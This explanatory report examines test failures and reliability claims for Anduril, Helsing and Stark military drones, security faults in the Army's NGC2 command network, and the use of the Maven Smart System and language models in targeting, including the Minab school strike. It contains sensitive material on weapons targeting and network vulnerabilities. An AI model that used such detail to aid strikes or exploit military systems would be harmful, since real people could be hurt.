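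In a routine follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril probably did not make the boats. The U.S. Navy says BlackSea Technologies supports its drone-boat program, which includes the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* about a test the following month, in which some GARCs ran Anduril's software and others ran software from L3Harris, a larger contractor.

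Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. That suggests the engines and hulls were sound. But control software that works well in its developer's own tests can fail on another company's boat, for instance because the boat uses a different command format. Such a fault would appear only when the two are tested together.

Idling is a sensible response for a single boat that receives a command it cannot interpret, but it becomes dangerous when many boats do it at once in a busy exercise. Boats with the same software can all stop for the same reason, so a dozen stopping together is closer to one failure than to twelve. Likewise, 30 boats sailing correctly on one morning provide much less evidence than 30 separate trials.

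Other companies' boats had accidents that summer too. In Manson's account of the June test, a boat running L3Harris software suddenly accelerated while tied to the vessel towing it. The towing vessel capsized and threw its captain into the water. Investigators found that someone on the dock had accidentally sent a command that released a safety lock. The remedies were a physical button on the boats and a clearer display of the mode they were in. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. Reuters reported that in July, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch that had stalled one boat, another ran into it. BlackSea had built one of the boats and its rival Saronic the other.

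GARCs using Lattice have since worked at least once in a demanding setting. During the 2026 RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, an armed GARC using Lattice struck the retired warship *Peleliu*, according to Sandboxx (2026). It was one of several weapons that hit the ship before it sank. Judging the system's reliability from this hit also requires knowing how many boats set out.

Buyers have since tried two ways of dividing the work. For a new family of small Navy boats designed by the British firm Kraken, Anduril will build the hulls and install Lattice, ASDNews (2026) reported. One company is then responsible for the whole boat, but it is also in a strong position to judge its own work, as Boeing was on SBInet. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build its first drones meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, while six other companies compete to write the autonomy software, according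 to Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. The competition lets the Air Force compare programs and replace a poor one, but it also creates more combinations of aircraft and software to test.

### Anduril's defense of failing early

Anduril responded in a blog post, which Chomsky summarized in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. It said that more than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that the reported incidents were a small part of that work. Its spokeswoman told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments.

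The post gave examples of quick repairs. At one trial, engineers found a software fault that made the Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. They stopped, fixed it, and flew the drone successfully two days later. Anduril also admitted that Altius and Ghost had struggled early in the war in Ukraine, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10% to 15%. It said its engineers had worked beside Ukrainian units ever since, and that Ghost X later met new standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests. Anduril made a similar case for an Army command network it is building with Palantir, in which reviewers had found security weaknesses.

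Much of this is right. A test program that never produces a failure is probably too easy, and a fault found on a test range does far less harm than one found in combat. Hart, who co-wrote a book with Palantir's technology chief, supports this argument with the example of the Cold War, when American engineers tested weapons until they broke. Critics also cannot calculate a failure rate from a handful of reported crashes, because reporters are less likely to hear about successful flights. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed.

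Anduril's defense is weaker where its products were used outside the test range. The SBU soldiers were using the drones in combat, and the sailors in the Navy exercise had to go out at night to tow the boats. Anduril can reasonably expect tolerance for a prototype if it tells users that it is one. The Daily Upside reports the charge that competitors supplied the stories. That may be true, but it doesn't change what Air Force testers and Navy sailors wrote in their own documents.

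Some investors and buyers make the same distinction. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* quotes a British defense official who thinks companies without failures are not pushing hard enough. It also quotes Nicholas Nelson of the investment firm Archangel, who calls "fake it till you make it" dangerous in defense. Ukrainian soldiers told the outlet they may have to choose between equipment they know to be 80% effective and something new. If the new equipment is worse, people can die.

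Anduril wrote that an "85 percent solution" now is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Few people would disagree, but the buyer still needs to know whether a system is an 85 percent solution or a 50 percent one.

### Hours and success rates

Total flying time is a poor measure of how often a drone succeeds, because a drone that crashes soon after launch adds almost nothing to the total. For example, 500 successful Altius flights of four hours each would total 2,000 hours. If another 500 drones crashed within a minute of launch, they would add only about eight hours, but the success rate would fall from 100% to 50%. Flying hours do show that the drone can stay in the air, and they help engineers predict wear.

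The buyer needs the number of attempts, the number of successes and a definition of success agreed in advance. Statisticians can then work out how reliable the drone is likely to be. If the drone really worked only 95% of the time, it would succeed 59 times in a row with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 59, which is just under 5%. So a buyer who sees 59 successes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that reliability is at least 95%. Every failure raises the number of trials needed:

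| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If the two Altius crashes were the only failures in 100 comparable flights, the observed failure rate would be 2%, but the true rate could be about 6%. If they were the only failures in 1,000, the true rate would probably be below 0.7%. Anduril could therefore support its best argument with evidence by publishing the number of flights and failures for each model.

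Anduril wrote that one Army brigade flew its Ghost X drone for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties, but it did not report how many sorties failed. If only one of 400 had failed, the underlying failure rate would very likely be below 1.2%, a strong result for a small drone. The company also wrote that the brigade performed 300% more effectively against the opposing force than units without Ghost X. That figure could refer to targets found, mock kills or something else, and the brigade may have differed from other units in more than its drones.

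A single successful flight after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, since a drone that fails half the time could easily pass one test. Engineers need fewer flights if they know exactly what broke and can reproduce the fault on the ground, because they have other evidence that they removed the cause. The engineers who fixed the launch tube may well have had such evidence.

### Jamming and software updates

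This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble one another and future missions, which isn't true when jamming varies between flights. Suppose a drone succeeds in 95% of flights on a quiet test range and 15% of flights under heavy jamming, the upper end of the estimate Anduril gave for many drones early in the war. If half its missions meet such jamming, it will succeed in about 55% of them. Another thousand flights on the quiet test range would make the 95% figure more precise but would not show how often the drone succeeds under jamming.

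Defenses also improve after the tests. Russia's Lancet and Molniya drones were long among its most effective weapons near the front, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). In the week to November 4, 2026, Russia launched 7,947 of them, and Ukraine's general staff reported stopping 7,225, or 91%. The general staff has an interest in reporting a high figure, but a success rate that Russia measured in an earlier year would still be a poor guide to how the drones perform now.

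Software updates cause a similar problem. Anduril told Reuters that its teams push updates "in real time", which is valuable when the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, but it also means the 2,000 hours probably cover many versions of Altius. An update to the navigation software leaves the evidence about the wings largely intact, but an error in it could bring down a drone whose previous version flew perfectly. Engineers can reduce this risk by rerunning a fixed set of trials, some under jamming, after every important change and recording which version flew each time. A buyer who gets only a lifetime total cannot tell how much of it the current version flew.

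### Helsing and Stark in trials and at the front

Two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark, sell drones similar to the strike version of Altius. These are loitering munitions, which can circle over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. In October 2025 Stark took four of its Virtus drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya and launched two. Both missed by a wide margin, according to Resilience Media. Virtus also failed in a German trial that autumn. It missed on all four attempts across the two trials, according to The Spectator Australia. Helsing hit five targets in the British trial and 17 in the German one, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*, which drew on the Financial Times.

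Stark's four misses in a row are too few to rule out a true hit rate of up to about 50%. Helsing's 17 hits would support a rate of at least 84% if it had launched 17 drones, and a lower one if it had launched more. Stark replied publicly that it had crashed "a hundred times" and that this was how it tested, which was a blunter version of Anduril's response.

Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior officer, said in December 2025 that both companies' drones had achieved a hit probability above 90% in recent tests. A drone with a 90% hit probability would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. So either Virtus improved a great deal in weeks, the later tests were easier, or Breuer's figure rested on a few launches. Showing a hit probability above 90% with 95% confidence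 takes at least 29 launches, even if every one hits.

Helsing's newer HX-2 drone took off successfully in only 25% of attempts in frontline tests with a Ukrainian brigade, according to an internal German defense ministry presentation that Bloomberg obtained and BB.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026) described. The presentation, dated November 20, 2025, listed the catapult among the causes. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reported that, according to people familiar with the tests, some of the AI components for autonomous control were also missing and Ukraine had paused further orders. The ministry said that its leaders had not reviewed or approved the presentation, according to Particle News' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone*.

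Helsing rejected the take-off figure, called its first documented hit rate "encouraging" and said it was too early to judge the drone, according to UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues*. A company can report a high hit rate despite a low take-off rate if it counts only the drones that flew, as the Pentagon's F-117 figure counted only the bombs dropped. If a quarter of the drones take off and 90% of those hit, about 22% of the drones a crew unpacks hit a target.

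DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) followed a crew flying Helsing's HX-2 drone near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The motor failed at the first launch. The drone took off on the second attempt, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew aborted the mission. On its next deployment, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. The unit's senior sergeant said he would keep using the drone. He added that Helsing's older HF-1 had also done badly at first, but had hit more than half of its targets in that area after the company responded to complaints.

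That is the best evidence in this group for developing weapons by failing early, although it comes from one unit. It also took time, which left Ukraine with unused drones. By November 2025 about 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in storage, Kyiv Post reported from the same presentation. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer a question about the current hit rate. By October 2026 demand for the HX-2 was growing among Ukrainian units, according to *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026). When soldiers ask for a drone after trying it, that is good evidence that it is useful to them, even without a published hit rate.

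### Contracts that wait for the tests

Germany signed contracts with both companies in February 2026. Stark's was worth an initial €269 million and could have grown to €2.86 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post. But parliament's budget committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for anything more (Table.Media, *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits*, 2026). When it announced the signing, Stark (2026) said Virtus had "demonstrated its performance, accuracy and reliability" in extensive joint testing with the German military, but did not mention the misses in that passage.

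The German government's firm orders cover only the drones needed for qualification, the tests a weapon must pass before the military may use it. Parliament allows bulk purchases only after that, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The contracts also define criteria for ending them, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). These terms limit the public expense of early failures and give the companies a reason to correct them.

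Virtus passed its tests with live warheads in August 2026, and the HX-2 passed in November. These tests covered the final approach, the hit and the explosion, so they don't show how either drone copes with jamming. The overall qualification is still under way. Later in November, the HX-2 hit tanks in front of the German army chief at a range in Lithuania (Mukhina, 2026, *German army chief watches drones from Helsing*). The army plans to equip its brigade there from 2027. Denmark has also bought Virtus, and a reconnaissance regiment has become the first Danish unit to finish training on it, hartpunkt reported on December 4 (*Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein*, 2026).

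The test failures have not visibly hurt Anduril's business. By April 2026 it had won a US military deal that could reach $20 billion, according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026). In July one of its rocket motors exploded at a test site in Mississippi. *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026) reported that the company called the explosion routine, but insiders described a slipping schedule. The case for failing early depends on speed, so a buyer can check it against delivery dates as well as crash counts.

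## The Army's NGC2 network: a security warning before fielding

An early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army network that Anduril is building with Palantir, had serious faults. In September 2025 an Army official warned in an internal memo that any authorized user of the prototype could see everything on it. The Army and Anduril say they fixed most of the problems within weeks. In 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's shared data system.

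### What NGC2 connects

Army commanders get maps, artillery data, drone video and supply reports from separate systems that exchange information badly. The Army wants NGC2 to bring all of this into one picture. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers and how much money the Army requested for each in fiscal year 2026:

| Layer | What it provides | Request (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
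| Transport | Radios and satellite links that move information | $1,742 |
| Infrastructure | Computers, storage and cloud services | $1,211 |
| Data | A common source of data for all applications, partly through AI services | $140 |
| Application | The tools that soldiers use | $215 |

The data layer accounts for only about 4% of the $3.3 billion, but every application depends on it.

In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril an 11-month, $99.6 million other transaction agreement to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Anduril's partners included Palantir, Microsoft, the logistics software firm Govini and the AI company Striveworks, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. Anduril's Lattice software, which also controlled the Navy's drone boats, connected the parts. Lockheed Martin developed a rival prototype with the 25th Infantry Division.

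The Army rated both prototypes as having low technical risk. It regarded Anduril's as an expansion of earlier work, with more vehicles, for example, and the team had already taken part in a successful battalion-level test that March. That is a fair reason to expect the software to run, but a larger network also has more users and more outside applications, which makes it harder to control who sees what.

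### A fast start at Fort Carson

The division first fired live artillery with NGC2 in September 2025, during the Ivy Sting 1 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. In Soldier Systems' *How Anduril and the Army Are Rewriting Fire Missions with NGC2*, Anduril emphasized that this was only eight weeks after the award. The company wrote that the division had run its whole targeting process on Anduril and Palantir software, "firing faster, more reliably, and more resiliently than legacy systems".

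Soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the new software beside crews using the old equipment. Anduril wrote that one team struggled with delays while the other fired in seconds. A difference that large would show up in 26 missions, so the claim about speed is believable. The claim about reliability needs more evidence, because even if none of the 26 missions failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. Testing resilience would also require somebody to jam or attack the network.

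### What the memo found

On September 5, ten days before the exercise, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo in which he rated the prototype "very high risk". He was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the prototype's authorizing official. He also called the system a "black box" in the memo, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

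BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the main findings:

- **Access:** Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or need for the information.
- **Logging:** The system kept no record of what users did, so the Army could not tell whether someone had misused classified information.
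- **Outside applications:** The platform hosted third-party applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

The lack of access rules conflicted with the Pentagon's "zero trust" principles, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Under zero trust, a network keeps checking what each user may do, even after login.

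Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably get into the platform and stay there undetected. He also criticized "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

The public accounts of the memo do not report a break-in or show how many of the 600 or more unassessed vulnerabilities were dangerous. But without logs, the Army could not have ruled out that someone had already misused the system.

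### Why these faults come from joining the parts

A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. That may well be true and is compatible with the memo. Even if each company secures its own product, somebody has to set common rules for all of them. When several applications share one pool of data, the network needs a single list of users, a label on each piece of data, and a check that compares the two every time someone requests data.

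A made-up example shows how much the check matters. Suppose 1,000 people have accounts, and the enemy has a 0.1% chance of getting into each account in a given month. The enemy then has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one that month. If every account can open every file, the enemy has the same chance of reading the most sensitive files. If only 20 people can open those files, the chance falls to about 2%, provided the enemy cannot use one account to break into another.

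Outside applications create a similar problem because an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. Suppose a platform has 40 applications, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker in. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If better vetting cuts the chance for each application to 0.5%, the chance for the platform is still about 18%, so the platform also needs a way to notice and isolate an application that misbehaves.

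AI makes access rules more important. A language model that answers questions from the common data could reveal secret material to a soldier without the right clearance, unless the platform checks that soldier's permissions before the model retrieves anything. With logs, investigators could also see which data the model had used when it gave a bad recommendation.

### The replies, and the evidence for a fix

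The news site Breaking Defense obtained the leaked memo and reported on it on October 1, 2025. Anduril told Reuters that the memo reflected "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program", and that the company had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and reduce the security problems.

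In an interview on October 3, Garciga said that the companies had fixed many issues within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Army officials also said that the repairs had allowed Ivy Sting 1 to begin on September 15 without delay. By Garciga's account, at least one application still had flaws weeks after the exercise began, although the division may not have used it there.

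Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, was more specific, saying that Lattice already had the missing features and engineers had simply turned them on, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). He accused the leakers of bad faith, saying they knew this. His account is plausible, since engineers often leave access controls off while they get a prototype working, and switching them on could take days, which fits Garciga's timeline. But it does not explain why the platform hosted applications the Army had not assessed. Soldiers were also about to use the prototype as it was then configured, so Chiulli was right to rate that version.

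The strongest public evidence of improvement came almost a year later, from reporters the Army invited to an exercise in the Mojave Desert. By then NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernizing command and control, told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. The Army had excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command had assessed the network's defenses during the previous year's tests.

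In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior by an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is better evidence than a description of procedures because the safeguard responded to a real event, and it directly addresses the memo's complaint about outside applications.

Less is known about the other two faults. Commanders had asked vendors to let soldiers log in once, because typing long passwords with combat gloves in a moving vehicle was impractical. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, said that layered security controls still work in the background. If one login opens many applications, the rules about what each user can see matter even more, and the Army has not published a test of those rules. A second assessment by Chiulli's office, using the same measures as the first,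 would show whether the fixes worked, but none appears to be public.

### Exercises and contracts in 2026

After Ivy Sting 1, the division tested NGC2 about once a month. Zach Kramer of Anduril described the cycle as planning, three weeks of development, a field test and then changes based on soldiers' feedback. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the division had met 11 of 13 critical objectives by the third exercise. Ellis said one piece of software was not quite ready but had not been due until January.

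The Army's test command reported progress in all four layers during another exercise in January and February 2026, but noted that the transport layer had not been pushed to its full capacity. It left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to future tests. About five months after Chiulli's memo, the Army was therefore still planning part of the security work that outsiders might have assumed was complete.

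In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, still in partnership with Palantir, over Lockheed Martin to lead the common data layer, and assigned Lockheed to help implement Anduril's product. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) attributes the choice to the exercises by the two divisions. But the Army made the choice a month before Project Convergence Capstone 6, the desert exercise that tested the prototype in combat-like conditions.

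Senior leaders called the desert exercise a success. DefenseScoop (2026) reported after four days there that soldiers in smaller units found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. But *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that hardware performed so poorly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets. Their new drones were not yet connected to NGC2. None of these problems is much evidence about the data layer, so an earlier desert test might not have changed the Army's choice of company.

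In October 2026 Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific. The Army committed only $162.8 million for the base period, so it can still stop if the next stage goes badly. Army officials had told GAO that having several vendors let them revisit their choices, but every new application that companies write for Anduril's data layer makes that layer more costly to replace. Later that month the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for NGC2 applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Each new application will need the vetting that the early prototype's applications lacked.

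GAO's August audit found that the Army had no full schedule or life-cycle cost estimate for NGC2, although it hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. The Pentagon agreed to produce both the schedule and the estimate. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs more than $1 billion. GAO did not examine whether the Army had fixed the faults described in the memo.

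### A warning in writing

Chiulli's office could inspect the combined system, including the applications that other companies had added. A test of Lattice or of Palantir's software alone could have missed the faults. Chiulli was also responsible for security risk and had no product to sell. On SBInet, by contrast, Boeing wrote the test procedures and ran the tests itself. Chiulli checked the prototype when one division was about to try it, so engineers could fix the faults before other units depended on it.

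He also put specific findings in writing, which some of his superiors disliked. Michael Obadal, the Army undersecretary who had come from Anduril, said in October 2025 that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should have raised the concerns in a conversation.

Obadal has a point about speed, since a phone call can get an engineer working on a fault the same day. But a call leaves no record for a later official to check, which was the problem with the undocumented conversation in the missile-defense dispute. The Army can call the company first and then write down the fault and the date of the repair. Chiulli does not seem to have suffered for his memo. The U.S. Army website lists him as acting chief information officer, the post Garciga held in 2025.

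Palantir's shares fell 7.5% on the day Reuters reported the leaked memo, even though the company said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. Such losses give contractors a reason to prefer that officials raise security concerns in conversation rather than in memos. Keeping such a memo secret at first also makes sense for security, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker.

That reason weakens as engineers repair the flaws. Without the leak, outsiders would have had Anduril's article about fast artillery but would not have known that the Army's own reviewer had rated the same prototype a very high risk. Much of what they know about the repairs comes from officials answering questions about the memo. In December 2025, Congress was considering withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had enough proof that the system worked (The Washington Times, 2025). A condition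 like that could also require the Army to give lawmakers each security assessment and evidence that it had fixed the faults found in the previous one.

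## Maven Smart System: from image recognition to language models in targeting

Palantir, Anduril's partner on NGC2, also built the Maven Smart System, which US forces have used to choose and strike targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Commanders say it has made targeting many times faster, and the public evidence largely supports them. There is far less evidence about how often its proposed targets are correct.

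### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began in April 2017, when the Pentagon was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, had won approval with a demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, and that was enough to impress the deputy secretary of defense.

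By the end of the year the team had installed its models for special operations troops in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, the troops later found some uses for them. During one raid, a model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of the models' detections were wrong.

Google, an early supplier, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Cukor wanted a single digital map on which an officer could click a detected object and aim at it, and Palantir's prototype of that map became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began trying it in exercises in 2020. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first exercise, in which an algorithm found an inflatable tank on a base in North Carolina and the software passed its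 position to a Marine missile unit.

The corps took the system to Europe when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explained that the models were at first unprepared for snow or tanks. The team collected more satellite images and pressed its suppliers to retrain the models overnight. By May the corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

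### How the data, models and people fit together

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pieced together how the platform works from public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Its paper *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024.

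When a satellite photographs a missile launcher on a truck, Maven puts the photograph on a map alongside drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. A detection model trained on labeled pictures of launchers draws a yellow box around the truck, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. Maven then lists the weapons that could hit the truck and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Once a commander approves, an operator can order the strike in the same program and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

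Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counted at least 21 software and AI companies that had worked on the corps's version of Maven. The contractor ECS Federal was the systems integrator for the algorithms and added or dropped developers based on soldiers' feedback. Palantir integrates the platform itself.

Language models came later, with Palantir announcing in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Users can ask questions in plain language, get summaries of documents, and look for patterns among thousands of detections. GZERO Media (2026) reports that AI is also speeding up the work of finding and locating a target before anyone authorizes a strike.

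Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Manson said that language models were not finding targets in images but were speeding up the decisions that follow. Air Force Times reported that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts the legal justification for each strike. The difference matters because a reviewer can check a yellow box against the picture but has to read the underlying documents to check a ranking or a legal argument.

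Palantir says its software can work with any company's model. The Pentagon tested that claim in 2026, when it moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said he could not easily switch to another model because integrating one into classified systems takes so much work. Both statements can be true, since each new model still needs security approval and adjustment even if the software can accept it.

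### What the speed figures measure

| Period | Reported speed or volume | Setting | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2020 | 743 minutes to pass on one target | First exercise | Army Times |
| 2022 | 267 possible targets sent to Ukraine on the busiest day | War in Ukraine | Kraus |
| 2023 to 2024 | About 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war | Exercises | Probasco |
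| Before and after language models | Capacity rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day | Manson's reporting | GZERO Media |
| February 28, 2026 | More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | War with Iran | CSIS |

These figures come from different settings and measure different things, but all indicate a large gain. None includes the share of targets that were correct.

Probasco based the most impressive comparison, 20 people against 2,000, on interviews and on watching the developers and soldiers at work. But the corps was firing at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficiently it handled targets, so the developers worked to improve efficiency.

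Army leaders hoped that firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. People sometimes quote this goal as if units had achieved it. At that rate, if a team of 20 did nothing else and only one person looked at each target, each decision would get 72 seconds.

CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Some of the credit belongs to earlier work. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military has compiled Central Command's list of fixed targets over decades. A listed base takes much less searching to strike than a truck that moved an hour ago, so the first-day total does not show how fast the software finds new targets.

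### What is known about accuracy

A proposed target can be wrong in several ways. The model may draw a box around a rock, mistake a tractor for a tank, or correctly identify a vehicle that is carrying civilians.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during a 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State's leader, Maven's software detected a vehicle that US troops had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish whether the men were a threat.

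The best-known accuracy figures are Pentagon data on recognizing tanks, which Bloomberg published in 2024. Human analysts were right 84% of the time and Maven's models about 60%, falling below 30% in snow. These figures are better treated as historical because suppliers have replaced and retrained the models many times, but Air Force Times presented them in March 2026 as Maven's current accuracy at recognizing objects in general. The figures also don't include how often a model reported a tank where there was none.

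The drop in performance in snow fits other evidence. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, *Project Maven* describes models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle. Such failures can often be fixed. Probasco reports that soldiers who noticed a model getting worse as the weather changed worked with its developers to improve it.

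No later accuracy measurements are public. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the 2023–2024 exercises and that the system speeds up decisions without losing rigor, but it cites no test of either claim. Some improvement is very likely, given how much image recognition has advanced since 2024. The size of the improvement matters more to a commander, but outsiders have had little chance to learn it because the government has for years exempted Maven from reporters' freedom-of-information requests.

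### The case for the system

Comparing a model with an analyst on the same image understates Maven's value, because often nobody would otherwise look at the image. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. A model that is right 60% of the time can still help analysts decide where to look first. Cukor said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

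Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Speed matters most against moving targets, since a launcher may be gone within minutes of firing. Toh and Ayoub report that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, argues that regulation and bureaucracy have already deprived the West of its ability to deter China. Palantir says that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and more than 20,000 people reportedly used the system in May 2025. That growth suggests that officers find Maven useful, but it doesn't show whether the targets are correct.

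Supporters also argue that better AI would save lives. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed 10 civilians, and one member of the Maven team blamed the delay in putting AI on drone video. He may be right about that strike, since human analysts clearly make fatal mistakes, but there is no evidence that AI makes drone strikes safer for civilians in general. Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, found that civilian harm increased afterward, with no sign that AI had reduced it. This before-and-after comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because the campaign may have changed in other ways.

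### The war with Iran and the Minab school

Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Within a month, the number of targets struck had reached 13,000. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that by July Cooper was telling Washington the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace of strikes with military victory. Maven was built to process targets, so it cannot be blamed for that confusion.

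On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off and given public entrances and a painted sports field, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labeled it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used those records to create the strike coordinates without checking them against current images.

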